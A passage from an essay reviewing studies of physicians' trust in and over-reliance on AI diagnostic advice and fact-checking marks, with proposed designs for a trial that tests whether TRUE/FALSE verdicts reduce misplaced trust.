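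Some studies describe opinions as if they were behavior. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians review 315 cases with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. One version could use tools, such as a literature search, and showed the physicians what it had done. The physicians found its reasoning more trustworthy in 84% of cases. They ranked its final answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for the older GPT-4o.

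Yan and colleagues call this ranking "behavioral trust", but the physicians only indicated which answer they would be willing to adopt. The tools may also have improved the answers. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heartbeat. The version without tools recommended adenosine, which can narrow the airways. The version with tools started with the same plan but switched to verapamil after searching for guidance on adenosine in asthma. A physician could prefer the second answer because it shows its evidence or because it is safer. Even with the tools visible, the physicians sometimes ranked a wrong answer highest.

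High trust may also make people check less. In Warren and colleagues' experiment on general claims, participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the underlying evidence. This is only a correlation, and the participants were lay people. But if the same holds for doctors, a format that raises trust could lead them to open fewer of the passages that make it useful.

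### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the preprint on the 44-physician trial described at the start, reports that wrong advice lowered diagnostic reasoning scores. Physicians who got error-free suggestions from ChatGPT scored 84.9%, while those whose suggestions included planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points.

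Only three of the six cases contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the physicians lost about 28 points on the flawed cases. Their scores fell even though their training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

Long experience gives only partial protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to make the system look credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

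| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A list of TRUE marks could build up the same kind of confidence. At the Munich error rate for tumor board cases, where about 1 in 12 TRUE marks was wrong, a doctor who checked ten of them would find all ten correct about 42% of the time:

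$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^{10} \approx 0.42$$

She might then reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time, and meet the first wrong mark a patient later.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn from their patients' results when to distrust the software, in two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

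A drug's real effect is the recovery rate with it minus the recovery rate without it. In the first experiment this was 70% minus 20%, or 50 points. In the second it was 70% minus 70%, or zero. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | – |
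| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | – |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians gave the drug more often to the patients labelled "highly sensitive", so more of those patients recovered. Based on the recovery rates, one would expect about 65% of them to get better, compared with 48% of the others. Following the wrong label therefore produced results that seemed to confirm it. To detect the error, the physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group.

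In the first experiment, the physicians also rated how reliable the AI's classification was. The average rating was above the middle of the scale, but the ratings didn't predict how often physicians gave the drug. This is another sign that the trust clinicians report may not match how much they actually rely on the AI.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew only the disease's labels and the recoveries, and doctors have good reasons to follow an established classification when they know little else. A doctor reading a guideline passage has much more information, but she gets slower and weaker feedback from real patients than the physicians got in this experiment. No doctor would notice the 3.8-point difference in survival between six months and three years of ADT among her own patients, so she would probably never discover that a TRUE mark beside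 "six months" had been wrong.

Explanations that defend a wrong answer can do similar damage. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

### When the check is wrong

In all of these studies, the AI's advice was wrong and no second system had checked it. Atomic fact-checking adds a checker, which can be wrong too. None of the studies below gave clinicians wrong verdicts on atomic facts, but two tested something similar on other readers.

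In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted facts, such as a study's location or findings, from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched each answer. A third saw an AI's explanation of how the article supported the answer.

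Reading either the paragraphs or the AI's statement instead of the full article saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the AI's statement accepted more of the answers and were less likely to notice errors. There were early signs that this problem was worse for complex answers, which is a concern for treatment plans.

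The AI in this experiment was a poor checker by design. It was told to justify every answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A system that looks for errors should mislead people less often. But when it misses one, the reader is in much the same position as the third group, because an AI has assured them that the source supports a false statement. The result is a strong argument for showing the passage itself rather than a mark alone. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an earlier study, warns in its full title that this help fails when the models are "convincingly wrong".

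In the randomized experiment *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people saw political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. They believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly labeled them false, and dubious headlines more when the AI was unsure about them.

The first effect could arise when a checker marks correct advice FALSE, which could lead a doctor to drop a treatment the patient needs. The Munich checker seldom makes this mistake. The second effect could arise with the "not addressed" label, which some readers might take as mild approval because the checker has raised no objection. Doctors reading about treatment may well react differently from the public reading about politics, so designers should test the label's wording before relying on it.

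### Whether a FALSE mark lowers misplaced trust

A defender of the format can reply that most of these failures come from displays without warnings. The physicians who were shown planted errors saw confident advice and nothing that contradicted it. Atomic fact-checking would mark some errors FALSE and show a guideline passage with the right answer. The format could then raise trust in correct statements and lower it in wrong ones.

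The best evidence for this reply is the trial with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numeric rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

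According to the trial's registry entry, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. A green light was therefore hard to get, whereas a TRUE mark is the normal result in the Munich system and appears beside more than half of the wrong statements in tumor board cases.

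The gain of 7.6 points is about half of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. It shows that a visible warning can help trained physicians, which is encouraging for atomic fact-checking. But the physicians got both cues together, so either one could have produced the gain. The published score also combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong advice or made better use of the right advice. A light on a whole recommendation warns the doctor without showing which part to check, so marks on single facts might work better.

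Adams and colleagues' result is compatible with this reply but doesn't confirm it. If their clinicians saw only correct recommendations, the trial shows that the format reduces unnecessary distrust. The trial would show that the format also reduces misplaced trust only if some recommendations were wrong and clinicians trusted those less.

Whether the format helps overall depends on a balance. Suppose the checker marks a share $s$ of the errors FALSE. Doctors catch a share $c_0$ of errors without any marks, $c_F$ of those marked FALSE, and $c_T$ of those marked TRUE. The format leads them to catch more errors if

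$$s\,c_F + (1-s)\,c_T > c_0$$

With a checker that finds half of the errors and doctors who act on 90% of FALSE marks, the break-even points are:

| Errors the doctor catches without marks ($c_0$) | Errors marked TRUE that she must still catch ($c_T$) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 70% |

A doctor who would miss half of the errors without the format can check claims marked TRUE much less carefully and still catch more errors with it. A specialist who already catches 80% has little to gain, and a modest drop in her attention would make the format harmful. The calculation leaves out false alarms and treats all errors as equally serious, but it suggests that the format is more likely to help doctors outside their own specialty.

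### A trial that would settle the question

Researchers could measure these quantities by combining right and wrong recommendations with right and wrong verdicts. For the man with prostate cancer, the four combinations would be:

| Recommended duration of ADT | Verdict | What the doctor should do | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two to three years | TRUE | Keep it | She distrusts good advice |
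| Two to three years | FALSE | Keep it | A false alarm misleads her |
| Six months | FALSE | Change it | She ignores a justified warning |
| Six months | TRUE | Change it | A wrong mark misleads her |

The last row matters most, because it shows whether doctors still check a statement once the software has approved it.

The trial should randomly assign clinicians to see the same recommendations in one of at least four displays: alone, with guideline passages, with verdicts, or with both. If passages alone worked as well as passages with verdicts, the verdicts would be unnecessary. If verdicts alone raised trust as much as passages and verdicts together but led to worse decisions, trust would be the wrong outcome to measure.

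The main outcome should be the treatment the clinician finally orders, such as the number of months of ADT. Blinded specialists could grade how harmful each wrong order would be. Trust ratings, reading time and the passages each clinician opens would help explain the result. Asking clinicians for an answer before they see the advice would let the researchers calculate both reliance measures, but it also makes people think harder, so some clinicians should skip that step.

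Errors should not be too common. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, more than half of the recommendations were wrong and participants found out after each case, so they had far more reason for suspicion than a good clinical system would give them. Where possible, the errors should be real rather than planted. Vladika and colleagues' tumor board cases could provide examples for every row of the table, including the errors that the checker marked TRUE.

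Such a trial would not need more clinicians than the 356 Adams and colleagues recruited for the existing one. Suppose clinicians catch 50% of certain errors without marks, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 35% when those errors are marked TRUE. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, they would need about 170 independent decisions per group. If each clinician judges four such errors, and decisions by the same clinician correlate at 0.2, the requirement rises to about 270 decisions, or 67 clinicians, per group. Four groups would need 268 clinicians.
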